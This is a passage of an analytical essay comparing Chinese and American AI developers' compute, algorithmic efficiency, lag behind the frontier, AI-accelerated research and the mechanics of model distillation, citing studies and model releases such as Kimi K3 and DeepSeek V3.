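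Moonshot credits sparser experts, better data and training recipes, and two changes to the model's design. The first is Kimi Delta Attention, which replaces ordinary attention in 69 of K3's 93 layers. These layers keep a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text doubles their computation, rather than quadrupling it as in ordinary attention. Because a summary loses detail, the other 24 layers use a form of MLA. The second change, Attention Residuals, lets later layers draw directly on the output of earlier groups of layers. In most models, each layer adds its output to a running total, which dilutes early results.

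The 2.5-fold figure is Moonshot's own and covers all these changes together. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another developer's trials of one of them, Attention Residuals, on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. The change raised scores by about 3 points on a broad knowledge test and 4.9 points on a set of school mathematics problems. So the method works outside Moonshot, though these results don't show how much of the 2.5-fold figure it accounts for.

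Even if the full claim is right, Moonshot may only have kept up with the field. K3 came out a year after K2, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of industry-wide efficiency gains that range from a little under three times to four times a year. The comparison is loose because the estimates define efficiency differently, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some of the assumptions behind such figures can shift them by close to a factor of ten. But this evidence doesn't suggest that Moonshot is improving faster than its American competitors.

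K3 also has 3.3 times as many active parameters as K2. If Moonshot trained both on the same number of tokens, K3 took 3.3 times as many operations, and extra compute contributed more than extra efficiency. Moonshot argues for this kind of scaling in its technical report, warning that if open models stay at around a trillion parameters and improve only through post-training, they will converge with one another while the strongest closed models pull further ahead.

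### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

In January 2025, when R1 caused technology shares to fall sharply, many people believed that DeepSeek had built a frontier model for less than $6 million. The figure comes from the company's December 2024 technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage of V3's training | H800 chip-hours | Cost |
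|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The chip-hours are believable. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so the usual rule for estimating compute gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining. To do this in the stated chip-hours, chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second would have had to average 34 per cent of that peak. This is near the top of the range that Denain and Wu assume, but V3 did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is about twice as high.

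But the total covers only the official training of V3. DeepSeek's report says the total excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the later training that turned V3 into R1, and US agencies object that it omits the cost of data distilled from American models. The total doesn't include the purchase price of the hardware either, a cluster of 2,048 H800s that would cost about $51 million at $25,000 each.

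The experiments could easily have cost more than the final run. Final runs accounted for 9.6 to 22.6 per cent of research compute spending at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax. If V3's $5.6 million final run was a similar share, the research compute behind the model cost roughly $25 million to $58 million in total. That is still very cheap by American standards, but the $5.6 million covers only one training run, while the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 covers a whole year of work.

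A better comparison is between R1 and o1, the OpenAI model that DeepSeek wanted R1 to match. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, including V3's pretraining. It guesses that o1 took ten times as much, 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but this assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training.

Part of that gap also comes from timing. V3 came out seven months after GPT-4o, so DeepSeek could use newer methods. If efficiency improves threefold a year, seven months account for a factor of 1.9, which leaves a factor of about five unexplained. Greater skill at DeepSeek could explain some of the rest. R1 was also the weaker model on some tests, and OpenAI may have used less compute than Epoch guesses.

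### Gains that grow with scale

How much a method helps can depend on the size of the training run, which matters a great deal to a developer with few chips. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) treated efficiency mostly as a multiplier that was the same at every scale. They estimated that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

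Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where those gains came from. They took a small modern Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. They undid later improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

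They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. To reach a lower error, it needed 29 times less compute than the LSTM. They extrapolated the trend to the compute used for notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. At that scale:

- The switch to the Transformer is worth a factor of 352.
- A better balance between model size and training data is worth 3.7. Researchers at DeepMind showed in 2022 that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data they used.
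- All the other improvements in the calculation are worth 2.6 together.

The total is about 3,360, and the first two items account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large compute budgets have gained far more from better algorithms than those with small budgets.

The extrapolation is long, because the largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, roughly a thousandth of the number Kimi K2 uses for each token. Ho and colleagues had also searched data on published models for gains that grow with scale and found the effect negligible. But the newer work tested the designs directly, and its main conclusion held when the measured difference between the two trends was changed by 25 per cent.

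It is less clear what this means for China. Developers in both countries already use Transformers, so the gains from adopting them don't add to anyone's lead. The efficiency of a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models appears to rise by about 63 per cent a year compared with an LSTM, but it doesn't rise at all compared with a dense Transformer, because Gundlach and colleagues treat the mixture-of-experts design as a constant twofold gain. The danger for Chinese developers is that the next big improvement, like the Transformer, might look unimpressive in small experiments, and they could discard it if they lack the chips for large ones.

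*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses an extreme case to show how much this could matter. If A is the quality of the available algorithms and T is training compute, the usual model of capability is A × T. The alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T,

in which better algorithms help only a developer with enough compute to exploit them. Take A = 10, one developer with T = 2 and another with T = 20. In the usual model the second developer is ten times ahead (200 to 20), and in the alternative it is 50 times ahead (200 to 4).

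The same paper also raises the possibility that researchers found methods that favour large scale because the industry was building ever larger models and looking for whatever worked in them. If so, a developer that spends years working with few chips might find methods that suit small compute budgets. Nobody has shown that this has happened in China on a scale that matters.

Data may have contributed more than either camp assumed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the model recipes and public datasets of 2019 with those of the mid-2020s. They found that most of the gain came from the data, though they think it would be naive to conclude that work on models hardly mattered. One 2019 dataset had about 9 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Newer datasets draw on much more of the web, with trained classifiers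 selecting the text most likely to improve a model. Chinese developers can download the public datasets, but not the data that American companies collect or commission for themselves.

### Do the leaders have secret methods?

If American developers rely on methods that nobody else knows, more chips alone wouldn't let Chinese developers catch up. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) looked for such methods in data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used a regression to estimate how much training compute, industry-wide progress, the developer's own methods and the peculiarities of each model contributed to differences in scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

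The study did find that some developers get more from the same compute than others, up to 61 times as much as small developers. DeepSeek gets only 2.3 times as much. Putting the study's other coefficients into its formula gives about 7 times for Alibaba's Qwen team and about 10 times for OpenAI. These figures don't support the idea that DeepSeek was unusually efficient. They don't show that OpenAI was ahead either, because the estimate for OpenAI is so uncertain that the company may have had no advantage even over small developers.

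At the frontier, compute mattered much more. The best model's score rose from 30 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 85 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, while training compute grew about 5,000-fold. On the regression's scale, the improvement was 2.5. Compute contributed 2.9, industry-wide progress 0.7 and the developers' own methods 0.3, while GPT-4.5's relative inefficiency subtracted 1.3. Mertens and colleagues conclude that secret methods do more to make small models cheap than to keep a company at the frontier.

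This favours the view that chips are the limit, but the data have two serious gaps. The compute figures for large closed models are outside estimates, although the main result holds without them. The study also leaves out reasoning models, the clearest recent case of a valuable method that one company had first. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. "Secret sauce" covers anything that sets a developer apart, so some of it may be distillation from a stronger model.

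Models from the same company also varied widely in efficiency. After allowing for release date and compute, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. With this much variation, a Chinese developer can occasionally produce an outstandingly efficient model without being more efficient in general. Outsiders pay most attention to the best releases, so they could easily mistake one such model for evidence that its developer is generally more efficient.

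### Whether invention and imitation help the follower more

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how efficiency can help followers without removing the leader's advantage. Greater efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper to reach. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. Followers can therefore match the leader's earlier models, while the leader uses the same better methods to build more capable ones.

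A Chinese developer that matches last year's American model with a tenth of the compute hasn't necessarily become more efficient than its rivals. Followers can catch up, however, on tasks with a maximum score, because a leader close to that score has little left to gain. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results fit this pattern, since it kept up in school mathematics but not on harder tests.

By the same reasoning, Epoch AI thinks that invention is more likely to favour developers with more compute. They can run more experiments, including the large ones that show whether a method still works at scale, and they can pay researchers more. New research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, while junior researchers at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000, about half as much after adjusting for living costs. Google and OpenAI also produced the biggest advances of the past decade, including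 the Transformer-based language model and the reasoning model.

Imitation looks more promising, because knowing that something can be done saves a lot of searching. Academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But followers still have to work out the details and then run the training, which might take three months, and the leader moves ahead in the meantime. American companies can also copy Chinese methods, and more easily, because Chinese developers publish them. Epoch doubts that imitation comes close to making up for a tenfold gap in compute.

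The best evidence against Epoch's view is how short a lead OpenAI gained from o1, the largest recent breakthrough. OpenAI didn't explain how to train such a model, but DeepSeek released R1 four months later, apparently using far less compute. R1 was still behind o1 on some tests, though, and OpenAI had announced o1's successor, o3, before R1 came out. Fast imitation kept DeepSeek close to OpenAI, as Epoch would expect, but not ahead of it.

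A second reply is that scarcity makes developers efficient. Epoch accepts part of this, because a company with small training runs can more easily risk a design that might fail, whereas a failed run at the frontier costs many times more. Lambert has elsewhere called the idea of a large Chinese efficiency advantage misleading. But in a July 2026 podcast with Florian Brand of Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training models, he said he was coming around to thinking that Chinese laboratories got more out of their capital.

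Lambert and Brand, in *Open models recap*, suggest several reasons, and most have little to do with algorithms. Staff and other inputs may cost less in China. The research teams have two or three hundred people who concentrate on one model, and the companies have fewer customers to serve. A Moonshot engineer told Lambert that it helps to be catching up rather than pushing the frontier, an advantage that would disappear if Moonshot took the lead. Lambert and Brand also think that Chinese developers have much more compute than they had for their previous generation of models, so some of what looks like efficiency may come from extra chips.

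Open publication is probably the follower's best advantage. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes Kimi K2 as a scaled-up version of DeepSeek-V3's design. Z.ai adopted DeepSeek's MLA for GLM-5, and Ant Group adopted it for Ling 2.5. K3 also uses MLA, along with an improved version of V3's method for balancing experts. Each company can skip experiments that another has already run, so several small compute budgets work a little like one larger one. American frontier companies publish much less, so they have to repeat more of one another's work.

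Open publication saves Chinese developers from each having to find the same methods separately, but it doesn't give them methods that their American rivals lack, because American companies can read the same reports. The saving also depends on each company continuing to publish. Alibaba has kept Qwen4-Max closed, and if it and other companies also stop sharing their methods, each Chinese developer will have to run more of its own experiments, with far fewer chips than American companies have.

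## What Chinese developers would gain from more compute

Even when good methods spread quickly, a developer with less compute reaches each level of capability later than its rivals. How much later depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Suppose the frontier's effective compute grows by a factor of g every year, and a follower has 1/k as much as the leader. The follower is then where the leader was t years ago, where

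g^t = k, so t = log k ÷ log g.

Multiplying the yearly growth in training compute by the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency gives g. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020, and four- to fivefold a year overall since 2010. Published estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency range from a little under threefold to fourfold a year. The low ends of the two ranges multiply to roughly 12 and the high ends to 20.

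The world's total stock of AI computing power has grown only about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Bug's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*. The computing power used in training runs can't grow faster than that stock forever, and if its growth slows to the same rate, g falls to about 10.

| Leader's compute advantage (k) | Lag if g = 10 | Lag if g = 12 | Lag if g = 20 |
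|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.6 months | 3.3 months | 2.8 months |
| 3 times | 5.7 months | 5.3 months | 4.4 months |
| 5 times | 8.4 months | 7.8 months | 6.4 months |
| 10 times | 12.0 months | 11.1 months | 9.2 months |
| 20 times | 15.6 months | 14.5 months | 12.0 months |

If g is 12, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is about 11 months behind. Each time it doubles its compute relative to the leader's, the lag shrinks by 3.3 months, whether it starts with a twentieth of the leader's compute or half of it.

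To catch up, though, a Chinese developer would have to add computing power faster than its American rivals. If it doubles its chips over a year while they increase theirs 3.3-fold, it ends the year about two and a half months further behind.

### Why the real lag is shorter than the formula's

The formula assumes that both sides have equally good algorithms and that each company's training runs scale with its total compute. Neither assumption is quite true. A company that is behind can put a larger share of its chips into final training runs, or train for longer. Epoch AI attributes part of the growth in frontier training compute to longer runs, with duration growing by a factor of about 1.5 a year. Training for longer needs no extra chips, but the training methods become more dated during the run.

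The measured lags are shorter than 11 months. Epoch AI found an average of four months for open-weight models in early 2026, and *How far behind are open models?* gives eight to ten months on private benchmarks. By the same formula, with g at 12, a four-month lag implies a gap in effective compute of about 2.3 times, and a lag of eight to ten months implies a gap of five to eight times. If the real gap in compute is tenfold, Chinese developers are making up a factor of 1.3 to 4.4 by other means, such as efficient engineering, published research and distillation. Some of that factor may reflect training for the benchmarks rather than real capability.

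Some of these other means stop working as the follower gets closer, because nobody can copy a model that doesn't exist yet. Extra compute would therefore partly replace what Chinese developers now gain by following, so subtracting 11 months from a four-month lag doesn't show that they would be seven months ahead with equal compute.

In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Nathan Lambert also finds it surprising that the best closed models didn't pull further ahead from the second half of 2025, given how much more compute their developers had. He still expects them to pull further ahead, partly because of what their developers can learn from users.

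### What each use of compute would buy

Reinforcement learning is the quickest way to benefit from more compute, because a developer can start from a model it already has. Moonshot released K2 Thinking, the first reasoning model in its K2 family, in November 2025, four months after the first K2 model. Artificial Analysis (2025) noted that the two models had the same number of parameters and that Moonshot mentioned only post-training in its announcement.

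Attempts at long tasks, like serving users, need a lot of memory, so the type of chip matters more here than a count of H100-equivalents suggests. Epoch AI modelled chips running agents that each have 262,000 tokens in memory and process about 1,000 new ones per request. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, could do eight times as much of this work as an H200, although its advantage in 8-bit arithmetic is far smaller. The figures appear in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a report from the Russian technology site iXBT. When Epoch checked its model with Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved only about half the calculated output. But even if the advantage were fourfold, Chinese developers would gain much more from renting Blackwells than from buying the same number of H200s.

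More chips for serving users would increase Chinese developers' revenue almost immediately. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers in July 2026, and its existing customers faced long waits. Kimi K3 averaged 56 minutes per task on a set of office tasks, about 2.5 times as long as Claude Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). K3 took longer because it worked through more steps and wrote more, and because Moonshot's own service was slow. Extra chips would help mainly with the slow service. Moonshot has since offered a version of K3.1 Pro that runs two to three times as fast for twice the price, so it evidently expects some customers to pay for speed.

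Users also supply training data, though more slowly. Lambert argues that people who use coding agents at work constantly give them new problems, and that a developer can train on the results. He calls this the first clear technical area in which closed developers could dominate. If he is right, having too few chips to serve customers today leads to weaker models later. Revenue also affects model quality after a delay. Lambert expected Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding trouble as early as the second half of 2026, and the effects to show in their models three to nine months later.

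Falling costs could free some of the chips that serve users. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports Epoch AI's finding that the price of a fixed level of performance on graduate-level science questions falls about 13-fold a year. But customers usually want better than last year's performance, so a company with a waiting list could easily use a modest number of new chips to serve users, without improving its next model.

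Pretraining takes longer to produce results. The run may take only about three months, but experiments come before it and post-training after it. Moonshot took a year to get from K2 to K3. Having to build a data centre, or learn to run a much larger cluster without constant failures, would add more time.

Google's Gemini 4 shows how a larger pretraining run can improve a model. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* reports that Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 as the company's largest and most ambitious pretraining run so far. Its flagship version, Argon, scored above the trend on the company's internal capability index, and Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and investment.

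Using more compute for experiments would bring the slowest and least certain gains, because researchers have to find something that works before any model improves. They can try far more ideas on small models than on large ones. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) cites reporting that several Google teams can test different changes to the small Flash models in parallel, because these take less compute to modify than the Pro models. Google released the four Flash models while its flagship was still unreleased. A Chinese developer with few chips faces the same problem at a smaller scale, and more compute would let it try more ideas on models near full size.

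Researchers at a company with plenty of compute said they would trade some of it for coding agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a survey in which the median researcher would have given up 30 per cent of the team's compute to keep the best coding agents for three months. These are stated preferences rather than actual trades, and people with very few chips might answer differently.

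### From Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's update to Kimi K3 is the nearest thing to an experiment on extra compute. Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, has the same architecture as July's K3, but Moonshot used much more compute in post-training. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) compares the two models on tests run by Artificial Analysis.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
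|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (overall) | 44 | 55 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks on a computer's command line) | 13% | 67% |
| CyberGym-E2E (software security) | 58% | 95% |
| AutomationBench (work in business software) | 58% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions) | 47% | 52% |
| CritPt (physics) | 23% | 25% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 59% | 61% |

K3.1 Pro improved greatly at tasks where it acts, checks the result and tries again, but barely at tasks that depend more on knowledge and scientific reasoning. More reinforcement learning should produce this pattern. In Moonshot's own comparison on scientific work at the command line, K3.1 Pro scored 38.1, against 63.3 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 68.1 for GPT-6 Astra. A larger pretraining run might do more for knowledge and scientific reasoning.

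But besides using more compute, Moonshot improved its reinforcement learning framework, its handling of long texts, its training efficiency and its infrastructure, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. It described the extra compute only as significantly greater, so there is no way to estimate the return per chip. Moonshot may also have released K3 before finishing its post-training, in which case the first few months of extra work would bring unusually large gains that it couldn't repeat.

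The jump on Terminal-Bench is suspiciously large, given that the score on Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks rose only from about 56 to 61 per cent. K3's 13 per cent on Terminal-Bench may partly reflect a poor fit between the model and the test software, or the model's slowness if the test had a time limit. Moonshot may also have trained K3.1 Pro on tasks that resemble the benchmark, or distilled it from newer American models.

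Artificial Analysis has changed its index several times, so only scores from the same version are comparable. K3 scored 57 in July and 44 in October, although the model had not changed. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi*, a later listing, gives K3.1 Pro 46 instead of 55, probably because it uses the rebuilt index. The 11-point rise from K3 to K3.1 Pro was measured on the October version and might be smaller on the rebuilt one.

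The frontier also advanced between the two releases, which were a little over three months apart. By Raschka's count, K3.1 Pro's lag behind the frontier at release was about a month shorter than K3's, so most of Moonshot's improvement only matched the frontier's own progress. The gain still suggests that extra post-training compute can produce results within a single quarter, at least in skills that a computer can check.

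### Developers with plenty of compute that fell behind

Meta had far more chips than any Chinese start-up when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, but the model was a failure. Lambert blames office politics in Shao's interview, *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*. He says people described Meta's organisation as something out of *Game of Thrones*, with vice-presidents competing to show that their contributions had raised the benchmark scores. Meta reportedly considered abandoning Behemoth, the largest version, and hired heavily for a new laboratory.

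A year later the results still looked poor. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counted five companies that had been able to spend billions on a frontier model and judged that three of them, including Meta and xAI, weren't succeeding. It attributed Meta's poor results to dysfunction and leadership changes, and saw no obvious reason to think the company would ever make a frontier general-purpose model.

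That judgement was soon out of date. In July 2026 Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, nine points behind Claude Fable 5 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By October its successor, Muse Wonder, scored 1,857 on a test of professional work, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 1,866. K3.1 Pro scored 1,846 on that test but was ahead of Muse Wonder on the overall index. Meta is therefore close behind the leaders in late 2026. It took about 18 months to recover, with as much compute as it could reasonably use.

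xAI had a similar course. Epoch AI suspects that Grok 3, like Grok 4, was inefficient for its size, and Lambert said in the same interview that xAI "barely exists now". Yet Grok 4.5 scored 54 in July and cost less than a third as much per task as GPT-5.5. Kimi K3, from a company with a small fraction of the chips, scored 57.

ByteDance is the closest Chinese equivalent. It trailed partly because it banned distilling other companies' models and partly because of the demands of its popular app. Shao says the company has also focused heavily on video models, and Epoch AI guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro model was inefficient for its size.

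Good organisation, perhaps with help from distillation, can evidently offset a several-fold difference in compute for a while, so chips should go further at Moonshot or DeepSeek than they did at Meta in 2025. Lambert was struck by how willing Chinese researchers were to do unglamorous work if it improved the model, and thinks this willingness suits a company that already knows what it's trying to build.

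It suits a leader less well, and Lambert doesn't expect Chinese companies to invent new kinds of model as often as OpenAI has. On his visit to China, academics told him they were trying to encourage riskier research, while some industry leaders said privately that the education system would prevent it. Shao, who interviewed him, thought younger Chinese founders were more individualistic than this implies.

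### If AI speeds up AI research

So far, the value of a chip has depended on how people use it. That would change if AI models did much of the research, as Anthropic expects them to. Epoch AI warns that companies able to run more of the best models could then extend their lead in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

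METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, defended the cuts by saying the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, the speed-up comes partly from methods that Chinese developers could copy if they learned of them, and not only from the number of chips.

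Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself that October. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on the model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The evidence included a survey of 12 senior staff and an index built from 92 tests. The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, against 0.091 before, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), another iXBT report, gives these figures. AI wrote over 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to contribute to about 88 per cent of changes.

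At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August, told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the capabilities of DeepMind's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*).

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The change in Google's index means progress became 30 per cent faster. That is at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic, and it may be real even though the data couldn't establish it. Google had also released more models by the time Kavukcuoglu spoke. Still, the October report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, while an executive competing with OpenAI and Anthropic has a reason to talk up self-improvement.

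If the October report is still accurate, Google's progress comes mostly from compute and human research, and a given increase in chips would move Chinese developers forward by roughly as many months next year as it would now. If Kavukcuoglu is right, the leaders are getting better at turning chips into progress, and each year without more chips would set Chinese developers back further than the year before.

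If AI assistance speeds up the leader's efficiency gains, a lag counted in months would at first conceal most of the growing difference in capability. As a rough example, suppose a leader has ten times the follower's compute and AI assistance raises its efficiency gains from threefold to ninefold a year, while the follower's stay at threefold. Both sides' compute grows fourfold a year. After one year, the leader's advantage in effective compute has grown from 10-fold to 30-fold. But the leader's own effective compute has grown 36-fold in that year, so the lag is log 30 ÷ log 36 years, or 11.4 months, hardly more than before. After two years, the advantage is 90-fold and the lag is 15 months.

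Published estimates of the lag also leave out unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration at Anthropic is much clearer when the data include its unreleased models. Anthropic's researchers use these models, but Chinese developers can't buy access to them.

Chinese developers can use AI in research too, but doing so on OpenAI's scale is expensive. In October OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the tenth who used the most each used at least $23,000. If 200 researchers at a Chinese laboratory each used the median amount for 250 working days a year, the annual bill would be $120 million, about half of what MiniMax was spending on all its compute in 2025. A cheaper Chinese model might halve the cost, but it would be a weaker assistant.

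The agents also can't do everything yet. OpenAI estimates that they complete 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeed at 79 per cent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involve writing code for running models. People still do enough of the work that a developer that is behind can compete if it has good researchers.

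### A modest increase and a large one

If a leading Chinese developer's compute doubled or tripled relative to its American rivals, the formula gives a gain of 3.3 to 5.3 months. One to three months seems more likely, because some of the chips would serve customers and some would replace gains the developer now gets from imitation. Coding and other tasks with checkable results would improve first, probably within three to six months. Broader knowledge and scientific skill would improve only after the next pretraining run. The developer would still trail its American rivals, but by less.

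An increase that only matched American growth would leave the gap unchanged. In the supply scenarios, if chip sales reopened, the ratio of American to Chinese compute at the end of 2027 would be about 6 to 1, instead of the 16 to 1 expected if controls hold. By the formula, that difference amounts to nearly five months, rising to almost seven by the end of 2028. These figures are based on national totals, so the effect on any one developer could be quite different.

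A tenfold relative increase would give a company like Moonshot about as much compute as a leading American developer. The most likely result is near-parity, with Chinese models sometimes ahead on particular tasks, but reaching it would probably take one and a half to three years. Meta already had the chips and still needed about 18 months to recover from Llama 4. A Chinese start-up would also have to install or rent chips, learn to train much larger models and hire people to run the experiments, and it could repeat Meta's mistakes as it grew. If AI assistance is compounding, its American rivals would have moved further ahead in effective compute by the time the chips were working, so having as many chips as they do would no longer be enough to catch up.

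## How distillation works and what it can transfer

A developer that can't get more chips can still buy text from a model whose owner has plenty of them, and train its own model on that text. How much this student model gains depends on which of the teacher model's outputs the developer can get and when in training it uses them.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Before a language model produces a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

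pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising T makes the probabilities more even. Suppose a sentence begins "The cat slept on the", the vocabulary has only three words, and the teacher scores them 6, 3 and 0.

| Next word | Teacher's score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sofa | 6 | 95.0% | 66.5% |
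| rug | 3 | 4.7% | 24.5% |
| piano | 0 | 0.2% | 9.0% |

If the training data contain only the correct word, "sofa", the student learns that "rug" and "piano" are equally wrong. The teacher's probabilities also show that "rug" is about 20 times as likely as "piano". This difference hardly affects training at a temperature of 1, because both words have probabilities close to zero, but it matters much more at a temperature of 3.

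Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained students with a two-part loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = (1 − w) × T² × H(p, q) + w × H(correct answer, q₁)

H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

The first part is smallest when the student's probabilities at the raised temperature (q) equal the teacher's (p). If the student gives the three words probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, training moves them towards 66.5, 24.5 and 9 per cent. The second part compares the student's probabilities at the normal temperature (q₁) with the correct answer, and worked best with a small weight, w. Raising the temperature shrinks the adjustments from the first part in proportion to 1/T², so the factor T² keeps the two parts in balance.

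Hinton and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 mistakes on the test images, and a smaller one that learned only from the correct labels made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected one setting that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits.

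Developers can do this with their own models, or with another company's open-weight model if it splits text into the same tokens as the student. Models from different families usually split text differently, as Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase point out in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026). The owners of closed models often don't share the probabilities.

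### Training on the teacher's text

Without the probabilities, a developer can only train the student to predict the teacher's replies, with the same loss as in pretraining:

loss = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the teacher's t-th token. This loses most of the information about alternatives. In the cat example, the customer receives one word, nearly always "sofa". "Piano" would turn up about once in 425 requests, so estimating its probability would take thousands of requests for a single position in a single sentence. Developers make up for this with volume and with reasoning traces, which can run to thousands of tokens.

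In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) measured how much the working adds. They fine-tuned a student, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, on about 5,000 questions each from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MATH, a set of harder contest problems.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
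| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The jump on GSM8K probably overstates how much new ability the student gained. A score below 1 per cent on school problems suggests that the base model wasn't setting out its working or its answer properly, and the traces would have taught it to do so. On MATH, training with the working raised the score by only 1 to 5 percentage points over training on the answers alone. The choice of teacher mattered little. In the paper's main experiments, the same student learned from a far weaker open-weight model with 7 billion parameters and reached about 57 per cent on GSM8K and 15 per cent on MATH. A student this small apparently couldn't learn more, at least from 5,000 examples.

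Larger student models gain much more. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used its R1 model to write 800,000 examples, fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on them, and tested the resulting models on AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school pupils. DeepSeek did no reinforcement learning on these student models, but other groups later did, and *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) collects their results.

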